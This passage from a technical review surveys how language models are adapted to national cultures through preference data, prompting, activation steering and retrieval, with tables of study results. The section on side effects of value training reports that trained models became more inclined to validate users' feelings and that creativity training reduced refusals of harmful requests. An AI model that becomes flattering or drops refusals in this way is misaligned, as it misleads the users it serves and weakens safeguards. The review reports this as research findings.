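Giving a model the same prompt repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time. When they asked for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The request named no particular value, so the models could already write traditional answers but rarely did so by default.

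They also tried to steer models toward each end of the two value axes, using four methods that included SFT and DPO. All four worked poorly with answers from PRISM, even though 21 different models wrote those answers. The methods worked much better with sets of answers that a single model wrote under the new instruction. A national team can therefore use a foreign model to draft the answers, as long as the team makes sure that the answers disagree with one another.

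Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. In 44% of cases, annotators also explained their choice. At least ten people judged the answers to each of more than 2,500 prompts, so a developer can see where people in a country disagree before training on the data. If the developer pools all the choices, the model will learn the majority's preference.

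### What a few thousand local judgments changed

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a small preference dataset can improve a model's answers about culture. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese selected questions about their cultures from existing collections. Students living abroad added questions about things that people at home take for granted, partly by searching social media for posts about culture shock. Nine models answered each question, native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers formed a preference pair.

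The training set has 1,513 questions in Chinese, 757 in Japanese and 644 in Arabic. For the test, models wrote free-text answers to 150 other questions per culture, in that culture's language. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 against a human reference answer, and its grades had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. The table compares DPO on CARE with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset translated from English.

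| Model | Arabic: untuned | Arabic: general data | Arabic: CARE | Chinese: untuned | Chinese: general data | Chinese: CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that judgments about culture help more than general ones. The Chinese results for Gemma and Llama support this. In Arabic, however, the translated general data produced most of Gemma's gain and all of Llama's. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from better answers overall rather than a better grasp of Arab culture.

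Fine-tuning on CARE helped little when a model started with little knowledge of the culture, and it lowered Mistral's score on questions about specific Chinese people, places and things from 3.03 to 2.43. In Japanese, earlier training in the language made a much larger difference than CARE did. CARE raised Llama's overall score from 2.63 to 3.11, while Swallow, a version of Llama that a Japanese team had given continued pretraining and instruction tuning in Japanese, scored 5.69 before training on CARE and 6.01 after. Even on social norms, CARE raised Llama's score only from 2.47 to 2.80, compared with 5.47 for Swallow.

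Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on CARE's example answers worked much less well than training on preference pairs, and lowered Qwen's Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggested getting the SFT answers right first, but that advice applies to a base model. A team that starts from a finished assistant may do better with preference pairs.

CARE's scores combine factual knowledge with judgment, so they don't separately measure how far a model's values moved. Only nine annotators (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) supplied most of the ratings. Additional annotators largely agreed with them on a sample, but two Arab annotators can't represent countries as different as Morocco and Iraq.

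### Side effects on other values

As the experiments on Olmo and Qwen showed, training a model toward one value can change others. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, using 15 traits such as honesty, creativity and fairness. They selected pairs from existing preference datasets in which exactly one answer showed a trait, and switched the labels where necessary so that this answer was always preferred. They then trained a separate copy of each of eight models for every trait. The traits are not national values, but a team could use the same procedure to teach respect for elders.

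Some side effects were predictable, such as models trained for justice also expressing more fairness, but others were not. Training for any of the traits made the models more inclined to validate the user's feelings, and models trained for humor claimed more often to have a body. Training for creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests even more than training for deception or violence did, while training for honesty or legality increased refusals.

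Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests hardly changed, so a national team that checked only those scores would not notice if its model had become more flattering or less safe.

### Free-form answers and other languages

The two studies of survey tuning tested only questionnaire answers, and Zhang, Xu and Zhang used only English prompts. When Adilazuarda and colleagues tried survey tuning on a different task, recognising offensive texts, the assistant version of Llama became slightly worse (its score fell from 30.0 to 28.0). CARE's gains appeared in free-form writing and carried over to most of Guo and colleagues' outside tests of cultural knowledge, but not to Arabic exam questions.

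Arora and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how training changes open-ended writing. They gave their models 6,360 requests for writing about political issues, such as essays and raps, and counted how often the target trait appeared in the responses. The table shows the averages over all 15 traits for Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Neither | System prompt only | Training only | Both |
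|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Finished assistant | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Training noticeably changed the base model but had little effect on the assistant, where a system prompt produced nearly all of the change. These results used a common default for the penalty strength, β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.01 raised the average for privacy across all the models from 15% to 50% when they also received a prompt. A team that tunes a finished assistant with default settings could therefore blame its data for a failure caused by too strong a penalty.

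Few studies have tested whether a value learned in one language holds in another. A model trained on Arabic preference pairs to give weight to family obligations may still give American advice when an Arabic speaker writes in English, as many do.

### Whether targeting values explains the difference

Fine-tuning on targeted data sometimes works where training on ordinary text in the local language did not. Translated instructions did not give the Indian models Indian values, and Dutch conversations didn't reliably teach models which stereotypes Dutch people recognise. A likely reason is that ordinary text teaches a model to write the language, whereas targeted data teaches it which answer to prefer.

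Czolgowski and Iyasele describe the most direct test of this, an experiment by Jinnai. A model tuned on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. If that holds for other countries, a team could teach local values partly in English, the language in which models are strongest. The Community Alignment experiments also support the explanation, because changing how much the candidate answers differed was enough to make the values learnable.

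Other results fit less well. Survey answers target values as directly as any data can, yet Bielik may have learned little more from them than to pick higher numbers. General preference data nearly matched CARE in Arabic. Swallow's Japanese training, most of which was presumably not about values, improved answers about social norms far more than CARE did.

Targeting therefore seems to help mainly when a model can already give the local answer but usually gives another. A team can check this easily by prompting the foreign model for the local answer. If the model can write a convincing reply from a devout grandmother in Amman, a few thousand well-chosen pairs may be enough to make that outlook more common in its answers. If it produces only clichés, it will first need more text about Jordanian life, which the team can add through continued pretraining.

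## Cultural instructions in the prompt

Prompting a foreign model for the local answer tests what it knows and is also the cheapest way to change what it tells people. Tao and colleagues brought GPT-4o's survey answers close to Jordanian ones by asking it to respond as an average citizen of Jordan. But an assistant doesn't play that role when a Jordanian asks it for advice.

### Four ways to bring in a country

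In July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. For India, they asked each survey question in Hindi in four versions, translated here:

- the question alone, with no country named
- the question after the sentence "I am from India"
- the question with the instruction "Answer as if you are from India"
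- a request for a prediction: "How do you think someone from India would answer?"

They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 countries, collecting one response for each combination, or 21,008 in all. They then measured how much closer each prompt brought the model to the country's people than its answer to the plain English question had been:

alignment = distance before − distance after

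Suppose 70% of Jordanians answer yes to a question and a model answers no in English. The distance is 0.7. If the prompt changes the model's answer to yes, the distance falls to 0.3, so the alignment is 0.4. The table shows the averages. A negative number means the prompt moved the model's answers further from those of the country's people.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
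|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than role play. It closed only about a fifth of the distance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, a tenth for Qwen and 6% for Claude. These figures understate how much information the models have about public opinion, because a single answer can't match a range of opinions. In the invented example, a model with perfect information about Jordanian opinion would still be 0.3 away. Gemini's score also leaves out many questions, because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction requests. Many of its refusals were in Arabic.

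The gains were largest for countries whose values differ most from those of English-speaking countries. Prediction improved the match most for Jordan in three of the four models. It helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's match got worse for all three. The models seem to handle large, well-known contrasts better than small ones, which would also explain why naming Finland made GPT-4o's answers less Finnish.

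A country's distance from the West doesn't guarantee that naming it in the prompt will help, however. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models' scores with human scores on Hofstede's scales. Naming the country reduced the total distance between them by 22% for India, but increased it by 14% for France and 4% for Iran.

Wedgwood and colleagues also found that results varied by topic, with the clearest gains on religion, including the importance of God, and the weakest results on trust in institutions, fair elections and democracy. When asked to predict answers, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and did not reproduce the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Naming the country in the prompt would therefore do little to help a ministry that wants a model to account for how its citizens see the courts or the police.

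The study also tested three smaller models built for particular languages. On the Arabic questions, asking for a prediction moved Jais-2 slightly away from the local public (−0.022), while it moved GPT-5.4 closer (0.114). On the Hindi questions, Airavata gained 0.031, about the same as Claude but much less than GPT-5.4 (0.093). The score measures improvement over a model's own English answers, so a regional model that already answered like Jordanians would have nothing to gain. The scores therefore don't establish which model ends up closest to the local public.

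### Advice for someone who mentions a country

Of the four versions Wedgwood and colleagues tested, "I am from India" is the closest to ordinary use, and it had little effect. They point out that the sentence isn't a request for a different answer, so a small effect isn't necessarily a failure. None of the versions includes an instruction such as "Give advice that fits the values of most people in India", which is closer to what a government would put in a system prompt.

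Jeripity Venkata's study of personal dilemmas suggests that the weakness also affects advice. On average, the replies were more individualist than local survey answers, even though the user stated a country in 540 of the 840 cases. He also compared English prompts with local-language prompts for the same stated country. On his five-point scale, using the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, but had no reliable effect on GPT-5.4's.

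The language of the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for an explicit cultural instruction. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) similarly reports that moral judgments changed with the prompt's language but only partly matched the patterns of the corresponding cultures.

One possible remedy is for a developer to have the model first predict how people in Amman would see a family dispute, then use that prediction when writing its advice. This would use the kind of prompt that worked best on the survey, but none of these studies tests whether the advice would improve.

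### Giving the model a detailed character

A prompt can describe a person's attitudes instead of relying on what the model associates with a country. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) chose ten traits related to the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, national pride and trust in others, and listed every combination of their levels. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B generated a character with a name, a job and a short biography for each of the 93,312 combinations. A model then answered survey questions as each character.

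Without a character, the model's answers fell in the secular, self-expression corner of the cultural map. With the characters, they spread over a much larger area than real countries occupy. The same parameters can therefore produce answers typical of very different societies, depending on the description in the prompt.

Greco and colleagues tested how realistic the answers were by grouping the characters by continent, education and whether they lived in a city, then comparing each group's answers to 36 questions with those of real respondents. The match averaged 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across groups. That score is hard to judge without knowing how well the model would do with no character. Groups such as educated city-dwellers in Asia also combine very different countries.

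The set of characters isn't a realistic population either. It gives rare and implausible combinations of traits the same weight as common ones, and the nationalities the model assigned skew towards North America and Europe. A government that has its own survey data could correct this by using the combinations found there.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't use by default

Naming a country in a prompt adds almost no information about that country. If the model then gives the right local answer, it must have already learned that answer but defaulted to a different one. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. In their opening example, GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is and answered "orange", as an American would. It correctly answered "green" when the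 question specified pumpkins in Japan.

Researchers gave seven models questions about names, cities and customs, each with one American and one local answer to choose from. In one condition, the question was in English and followed a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". In the other, it was in the local language, such as Turkish, without naming a country. The researchers call the difference in the share of local answers between the two conditions the explicit–implicit localization gap.

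The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya 8B, a multilingual model, in Bengali. It tended to be smaller in larger models, for example 20 points in Llama 3.1 70B compared with 37 in Llama 3.1 8B. Putting a local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question greatly reduced the gap.

Some of this gap comes from ambiguity in the questions. A Turkish speaker who asks for a common name "here" could be in Berlin, so the Turkish option isn't the only reasonable answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B suggest that this ambiguity matters. Naming the country raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100% on questions about cities, but only from 75% to 86% on questions from CulturalBench, which have a factual answer. The 11-point difference on CulturalBench is the better guide to how much cultural knowledge the model leaves unused by default, and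 it is still substantial.

A country doesn't need to pretrain its own model for facts like these, because the foreign model has already learned them. The result is weaker evidence about values, because a model can learn what most Jordanians believe and still give advice that assumes the opposite. The small effect of including "I am from India" in the prompt suggests that this happens.

A failed prompt is also only weak evidence that a model lacks cultural knowledge. Sarvam-M's descriptions stayed generic when Agarwal and colleagues told it that the user was Indian, but the instruction may have been too brief to elicit more specific ones.

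### Steering the model from inside

Activation steering changes a model's answers without changing its parameters or adding to its prompt. It relies on the kind of internal direction that Yu and colleagues found for moral concerns. In June 2026, Dang and colleagues used it to move three small models toward four countries on the cultural map. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a dilemma with two possible choices, such as whether a company should keep its religious holidays. Make one text that ends with the traditional choice and another that ends with the secular one.
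2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations at a chosen layer, one of the successive stages through which it processes text.
3. Subtract the traditional activations from the secular ones, and average the result over many dilemmas. This gives a direction, v, that separates the two kinds of choice.
4. When the model faces a new question, add a multiple of that direction to its activations.

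In symbols, the last step replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the opposite way. Dang and colleagues picked the value of α that brought the model closest to the target country on a separate set of dilemmas.

The study combined steering with two kinds of prompt. The basic one described the model only as a person born and living in the country. The other gave a profile with a typical answer to each of the ten survey questions used to make the map. The Indian profile, for example, said that abortion is rarely justifiable. The table shows each model's distance from India on the map when it chose between actions in new dilemmas.

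| Model | Default | Basic prompt | Profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |

The basic prompt made almost no difference and moved Llama slightly farther away. Across all four countries, it produced a statistically reliable improvement in only one of 12 cases. Naming a country can therefore change a model's questionnaire answers without changing the choices it recommends, at least in models this small. Describing the country's values worked better, though not for Llama.

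Steering brought Gemma and Qwen much closer to the target, but this is partly by design. A model can usually be moved near a target on the map by adjusting how strongly it is steered. The information about India came from the survey, through the profile and the choice of α, not from the steering directions. The result shows that the models' defaults are easy to move, but not that the models understood Indian values.

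The profiles may also contain a mistake. They describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", although surveys usually find that people in both countries are fairly happy. The researchers may have read the scale backwards, in which case a model that follows the profiles will repeat the error.

Steering also had side effects. Moving a model along one axis of the map moved it 72% to 81% as far along the other. The two axes have a correlation of 0.47 among real countries, so the model may have learned a real pattern. But a government that wanted more respect for tradition could also get less tolerance. General knowledge scores fell too, from 60.8% to 53.6% for Gemma and from 73.4% to 70.0% for Qwen with the profile and steering combined.

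Veselovsky and colleagues also tried steering the model along a direction computed from the difference between prompts with and without a named country. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the share of local answers for Turkey from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt named the country. A direction averaged from the other countries still raised it to 68%. The model therefore seems to have a general way of adapting its answers to the place suggested by the language, but uses it too little by default. If that holds in larger models, a developer could strengthen this adaptation for many languages at once.

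Steering requires access to a model's activations, so a country can use it on an open-weight model but not on ChatGPT. Someone also has to choose which layers to steer and how strongly. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), which presents another version of the method, argues that choosing these settings is still easier than searching for the right wording of a prompt, because the number of settings to try is limited.

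### Caricature

Prompts that name a country can lead a model to portray its people as more alike, and more different from people elsewhere, than they are. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured this for six countries, including India, Kenya and the United States. They had four open-weight models simulate 300 people per country, then compared the simulated differences between countries with the real differences. When the prompt gave only the country, the simulated differences on World Values Survey questions were 184% to 461% of their real size.

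Some of that excess probably comes from models giving uniform answers within each country. Suppose Indians and Kenyans give a similar mix of threes and fours on a four-point question, with slightly more threes in India. A model that answers 3 for every Indian and 4 for every Kenyan turns a small difference into a total one, even though the answers are adjacent on the scale.

Detailed characters had the opposite effect, leaving only 14% to 28% of the real differences between countries. The researchers drew the characters' beliefs and lifestyles from the same list for every country, so the simulated Indians and Australians had much the same outlook, which may explain the result. On most of the standard measures of accuracy, these characters still did best in the majority of tests. A developer who relied on those measures alone could choose a prompt that removes most of those differences.

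Cultural prompts can produce caricature in stories too. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts. Naming the country in the prompt made every model's stories more alike, and a language model that compared the stories judged them more stereotyped. Steering produced more varied stories than naming the country did, and the same language model judged them less stereotyped and truer to the culture. No readers from those countries checked these judgments.

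### Long conversations and missing instructions

An instruction at the start of a conversation can lose its effect as the conversation goes on, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one proposed explanation is that the instruction becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows, so it receives less of the model's attention. The paper also cites work in which models gradually stopped following users' instructions and returned to their default behavior. A culturally prompted assistant would presumably return to the Western tilt.

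How far a model drifts depends on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found little drift in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding and writing, but a good deal when users discussed emotional problems. Those models had no cultural instructions, and they drifted away from their usual assistant manner rather than back to it, so the result may not apply to models that do have such instructions. Still, emotional problems often involve marriage, parents and duty, the subjects on which a cultural instruction matters most. A developer who tests such an instruction with single questions would miss any drift.

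*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) treats drift partly as a problem of deciding which new details about a user should change the model's assumptions about them. If a woman in Amman mentions that she studied in Toronto, the model has to determine whether that is relevant to the advice she wants.

Cultural prompting requires someone to write the instruction. A government can write the system prompt for a school tutor or benefits adviser that it runs on a foreign model, but when people use ChatGPT on their phones, OpenAI writes it. Few users will explain their country's values, and those who mention where they live will probably get only slightly different answers. A company could add a national instruction based on the user's location, but a secular Jordanian or a foreign nurse working in Amman would get advice tailored to people with different values.

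## Retrieval from local documents

A prompt that names a country can only draw on what the model has already learned. Retrieval can add facts the model never learned by putting passages from a document collection into the prompt. If that works well enough, a country doesn't need to train a model on its archives, since a foreign model can look things up in them. But retrieval can only find information that somebody has written down and that the search software identifies as relevant.

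### From the archive to the answer

In an invented example, custom in one highland district of Ethiopia gives the family house to the youngest son, who is expected to look after his widowed mother. The only written record is a 1950s court register in the district archive. After her father's death, an older daughter asks an assistant in Amharic who will get the house. Each step toward an answer can go wrong:

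1. Archivists scan the register, and software converts the images into text. The software may misread old handwriting, and if nobody scans the register, no later step can make up for it.
2. Software splits the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. The rule may land in one passage and its exception, for sons who have left the district, in the next.
3. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the model learned little Amharic, the numbers will represent the meaning badly.
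4. The same model converts the question into a vector, and software ranks the passages by their similarity to it. The daughter didn't name her district, so an article of the national civil code may rank above the register.
5. Software adds the top few passages to the prompt. If the register ranked sixth and the system keeps five, the model never receives it.
6. The model writes an answer and cites its sources. It may ignore the right passage or present one district's custom as a national rule.

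A common measure of similarity in the fourth step is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each of the six steps independently worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work about 53% of the time.

When retrieval does work, it gives the daughter a source she can check, which pretraining can't provide. She can open the cited page, see that the record is about 70 years old, and ask a lawyer whether the rule still applies. If the archive finds a later ruling, it can add the document that afternoon without retraining the model.

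### Web search and a curated collection

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared a curated knowledge base with the open web. They built the knowledge base from four existing datasets about customs, artefacts and stereotypes around the world, and tested it with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the open model OLMo 2 7B. They tested Google search only with Gemini.

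One test was BLEnD, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life in different countries. On its questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% without retrieval, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base and 74.2% with web search. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid without retrieval, but with web search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

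The knowledge base was less dependable. On BLEnD, it helped GPT-4o mini but not OLMo. On NormAd's stories about etiquette, it helped GPT-4o mini when the prompt named only a country, but not when the prompt also gave the relevant value. The retrieved passages often concerned the right country but the wrong situation, or the right situation but the wrong country. The knowledge base also lacked many facts about countries other than the United States, which was the subject of about 19% of the entries in one source and 25% in another.

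Retrieved text sometimes helped without containing the answer. With some versions of the knowledge base, the model answered the question about the Ethiopian team correctly even though no retrieved passage mentioned the team. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that a general passage on Ethiopian sport led the model to rule out foreign teams. Part of the benefit of retrieval may therefore come from emphasizing the country, which a better prompt might also do.

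Web search made Gemini choose stereotyped nationalities considerably more often in a test of about 4,600 questions. Each question asked for the nationality of someone described only as, for example, "a fighter", and the correct response was always to say it was unsure. Gemini did best on this test without retrieval. Web pages repeat stereotypes, and a model that treats retrieved text as evidence may repeat them too.

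Better factual scores also didn't lead to more convincing writing. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had Gemini write stories set in ten countries and recruited nine people from each country's culture to rate how culturally informed the stories were. Neither kind of retrieval changed the ratings significantly (p = 0.827). Retrieval did sometimes add detail, such as the many specific dishes and games in a story about a shared meal in Mexico. But with web search, Gemini sometimes summarised the subject instead of telling a story, and the raters marked this down. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that search would help a system that sticks to the task.

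### Whether the collection contains the answer

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact and the collection has it. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this with German texts about Aventuria, a fictional world. Without retrieval, two models of different sizes scored close to the minimum, and every version of retrieval improved their scores by a large margin. The larger model's mistakes were harder to spot because it gave names that exist elsewhere in Aventuria. A model asked about Ethiopian inheritance could similarly give a real rule from the wrong district.

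Gains were also large for Latin American culture. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) turned Wikipedia articles into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and gave a model facts from it. This removed 72% of the model's errors on a multiple-choice test. A graph built with the test in mind removed 78%, and ordinary passage retrieval did somewhat better than either.

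Results are weaker when nobody has checked that the collection covers the questions. Lee, Song and Kang (2026), in *CORAL*, gave a small Llama model passages from Wikipedia in 13 languages. They tested it on BLEnD questions in English and on 1,345 Korean-language questions about Korean culture, many from official exams. Their system, CORAL, has a larger model choose which languages to search, grade each passage, and rewrite the query if the passages aren't good enough. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the BLEnD questions grouped by how much digital text exists in the local language.

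| Wikipedia searched | BLEnD: little text | BLEnD: medium | BLEnD: much text | Korean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| Local language only | 51.9 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 53.5 |
| English only | 56.8 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 56.1 |
| All 13 languages | 56.5 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| CORAL, using Qwen3-235B | 61.8 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 58.9 |

On BLEnD, searching only the local-language Wikipedia gave worse results than not searching. A small encyclopedia may have no relevant article, but the search still returns the five nearest passages, which can mislead the model. The questions were in English, which probably made them harder to match with passages in languages such as Sundanese, spoken in western Java.

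Even for Korea, which has a large Wikipedia, translating the question and searching in English worked better than searching in Korean. The Llama model had only 3 billion parameters and may process English better than Korean. Still, a government can't assume documents in the national language will produce the best answers about the nation.

CORAL's gains are encouraging, especially for Sundanese questions, where accuracy rose from 58.0% to 66.8%. It often searched Indonesian pages as well as Sundanese ones. However, a model with 235 billion parameters chose the evidence for one with 3 billion, so the larger model's knowledge may account for part of the improvement.

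### Search in languages with little text

Search software can fail to find the right page even when an archive contains it. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) tested search and fact-checking in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. The health documents were translations of the same texts, so differences in subject can't explain differences between languages. Embedding models had to find the right document in all eleven languages, whichever language the question was in. The best model for the African languages averaged 0.222 on questions in those languages and 0.298 on questions in English, on a ranking score where 1 is perfect. Scores were roughly 50% to 70% lower when all the language versions counted than when only the version in the question's language did.

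That drop matters in countries where citizens ask questions in one language and records are written in another. For example, a Wolof speaker in Senegal may need a document that exists only in French.

Older keyword methods can work better than embedding models for cultural material. When Azime and colleagues searched within documents on culture or news for the sentences that show whether a claim is true, the keyword method BM25 averaged 0.542 across the African languages, while the best embedding model scored 0.521. Names of dishes, festivals and people may be easier to match by spelling than by meaning. But BM25 would miss the inheritance rule if the register used an old word for "house" that the daughter didn't know.

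Researchers have found larger gaps in tests of single languages. These tests used mean reciprocal rank, which averages the scores of many searches. A search scores 1 if the first correct passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. In *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer* (2026), the best general multilingual search model scored 23% lower in Amharic than the best model built for Amharic. Training two multilingual models on Amharic examples raised their scores by 32% to 60%, but they still scored lower than the best Amharic model. In Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, OpenAI's best embedding model scored up to 55.7 percentage points lower than a specialised one, according to *KinyaColBERT* (2025).

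These results support local training of a search model rather than an assistant, which can be a much smaller job. Azime and colleagues found that embedding models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters were about equally good at finding evidence, and that coverage of the language mattered more than size. Developers can also adapt a foreign search model. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) describes one that was trained further on nine African languages and had the best overall average score among open-weight models on tests covering 59 languages. Many dialects and the mixed speech people use in daily life are still poorly covered.

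Good search doesn't guarantee that the model will use the retrieved text. Azime and colleagues gave language models a document and asked whether it supported a claim, refuted it or left it open. Without examples to follow, most of the models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Marking the sentences that settled the claim often made little difference. The researchers suggest that the models relied on what they had learned in training, but many of the models may not have understood the task. Three worked examples raised one model's accuracy from 34% to 77%.

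Fine-tuning that model on about 2,300 claims taught it to use marked sentences on health topics, where the sentences raised its accuracy from 47.2% to 60.0%. On culture and news, they raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Retrieval also doesn't fully make up for thin pretraining in a language. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) combined keyword search with embeddings and prioritized regional sources, but accuracy on BLEnD remained low for Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. The paper attributes this to models seeing too little of these languages in pretraining, though gaps in the document collection could have the same effect.

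### Knowledge that isn't in the documents

For many places the documents don't exist in usable form. Azime and colleagues lacked suitable health documents originally written in the African languages, so they used World Health Organization pages that people had translated from English. An assistant searching such pages could answer in fluent Igbo but find nothing about how Igbo families care for the sick. For culture, Azime and colleagues added news reports where Wikipedia had too few articles.

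Communities can write or record what is missing. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retrieval from sources written by Taiwan's Hakka minority made answers about Hakka culture more accurate. Before a system could retrieve oral traditions, someone would have to interview people and transcribe what they say. Some communities may also not want sacred or private knowledge in a searchable collection.

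Domestic pretraining has the same difficulty, because a model can't learn from an unscanned register either. It also needs far more text than retrieval, which can work from one page. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, mixing a collection of 3 million tokens into a long pretraining run didn't help because the collection was too small. Retrieval is therefore the better choice for rare written facts wherever search in the language works. None of the studies described here compares retrieval with pretraining on the same documents, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

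Retrieval is a poor way to teach things that people rarely write down. Lee and colleagues note that informal norms and practical experience are often missing from encyclopedias. People in Addis Ababa know how many times to refuse a second helping before accepting it, or how to tease an uncle without offending him, but few record it. A document that explains why a joke is funny may not help the model write another. Tone and humor depend on many small choices in every sentence, which a model learns more naturally from large amounts of local writing or from example answers.

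Retrieval also helps only if the model searches when it needs to. If someone asks for help declining a wedding invitation without mentioning culture, a model that treats this as an ordinary writing task won't look up local etiquette. The pumpkin that GPT-4o called orange when asked in Japanese is a similar case, since a model is unlikely to look up something it can already answer confidently. A developer can make the software search before every reply, but then irrelevant passages will sometimes make good answers worse.

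Searching every time also takes more compute. Five passages of 400 tokens turn a 50-token question into 2,050 tokens of input, about 41 times as much to process. CORAL adds more because it retrieves five passages per language. If it picks three languages, the larger model grades 15 passages in each round before the smaller one starts to answer. Unlike the compute for pretraining, the compute for retrieval grows with the number of questions. The difference may be negligible for a small archive service, but it would be significant for a national assistant with millions of users.

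### Retrieving values

Researchers have tried retrieving values as well as facts, using surveys as the documents. In *ValuesRAG*, Seo, Yuan and Bu used a language model to summarise the answers of each of about 97,000 World Values Survey respondents. To predict how a person in another survey would answer a question, their system found the 100 respondents most similar in age, religion, education and other characteristics. A second model picked the best three, and GPT-4o mini read their profiles before making its prediction. The researchers reduced all answers to two options, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

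| Survey | Question only | With description of the person | With description and three profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| United States | 60.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| China | 40.2% | 48.1% | 53.9% |
| India | 61.1% | 61.6% | 70.0% |
| Latin America | 42.0% | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| Africa | 39.2% | 55.6% | 59.5% |

The profiles helped everywhere, most in India, and raised the average from 57.6% to 62.0%. But the system did no better than chance in Latin America and only slightly better in China. Using ten profiles instead of three lowered the average a little, probably because the extra ones were less relevant.

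Finding the wrong people only partly explains the low scores. In a separate test on the World Values Survey itself, Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a summary of each person's own answers to other questions. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% with only a demographic description. Knowing from a summary that someone values family and moderation isn't enough to tell what that person thinks about premarital sex.

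It probably reveals even less about a particular dilemma, since questionnaire answers poorly predicted people's priorities in the study by Yao and colleagues. Within the same community and topic, the priorities people stated were more similar across concrete situations. Retrieving local people's judgments about real family disputes might therefore be more useful than retrieving survey profiles. Yao and colleagues collected over 20,000 principles for behavior that participants wrote or endorsed on particular topics, but did not test retrieval from them.

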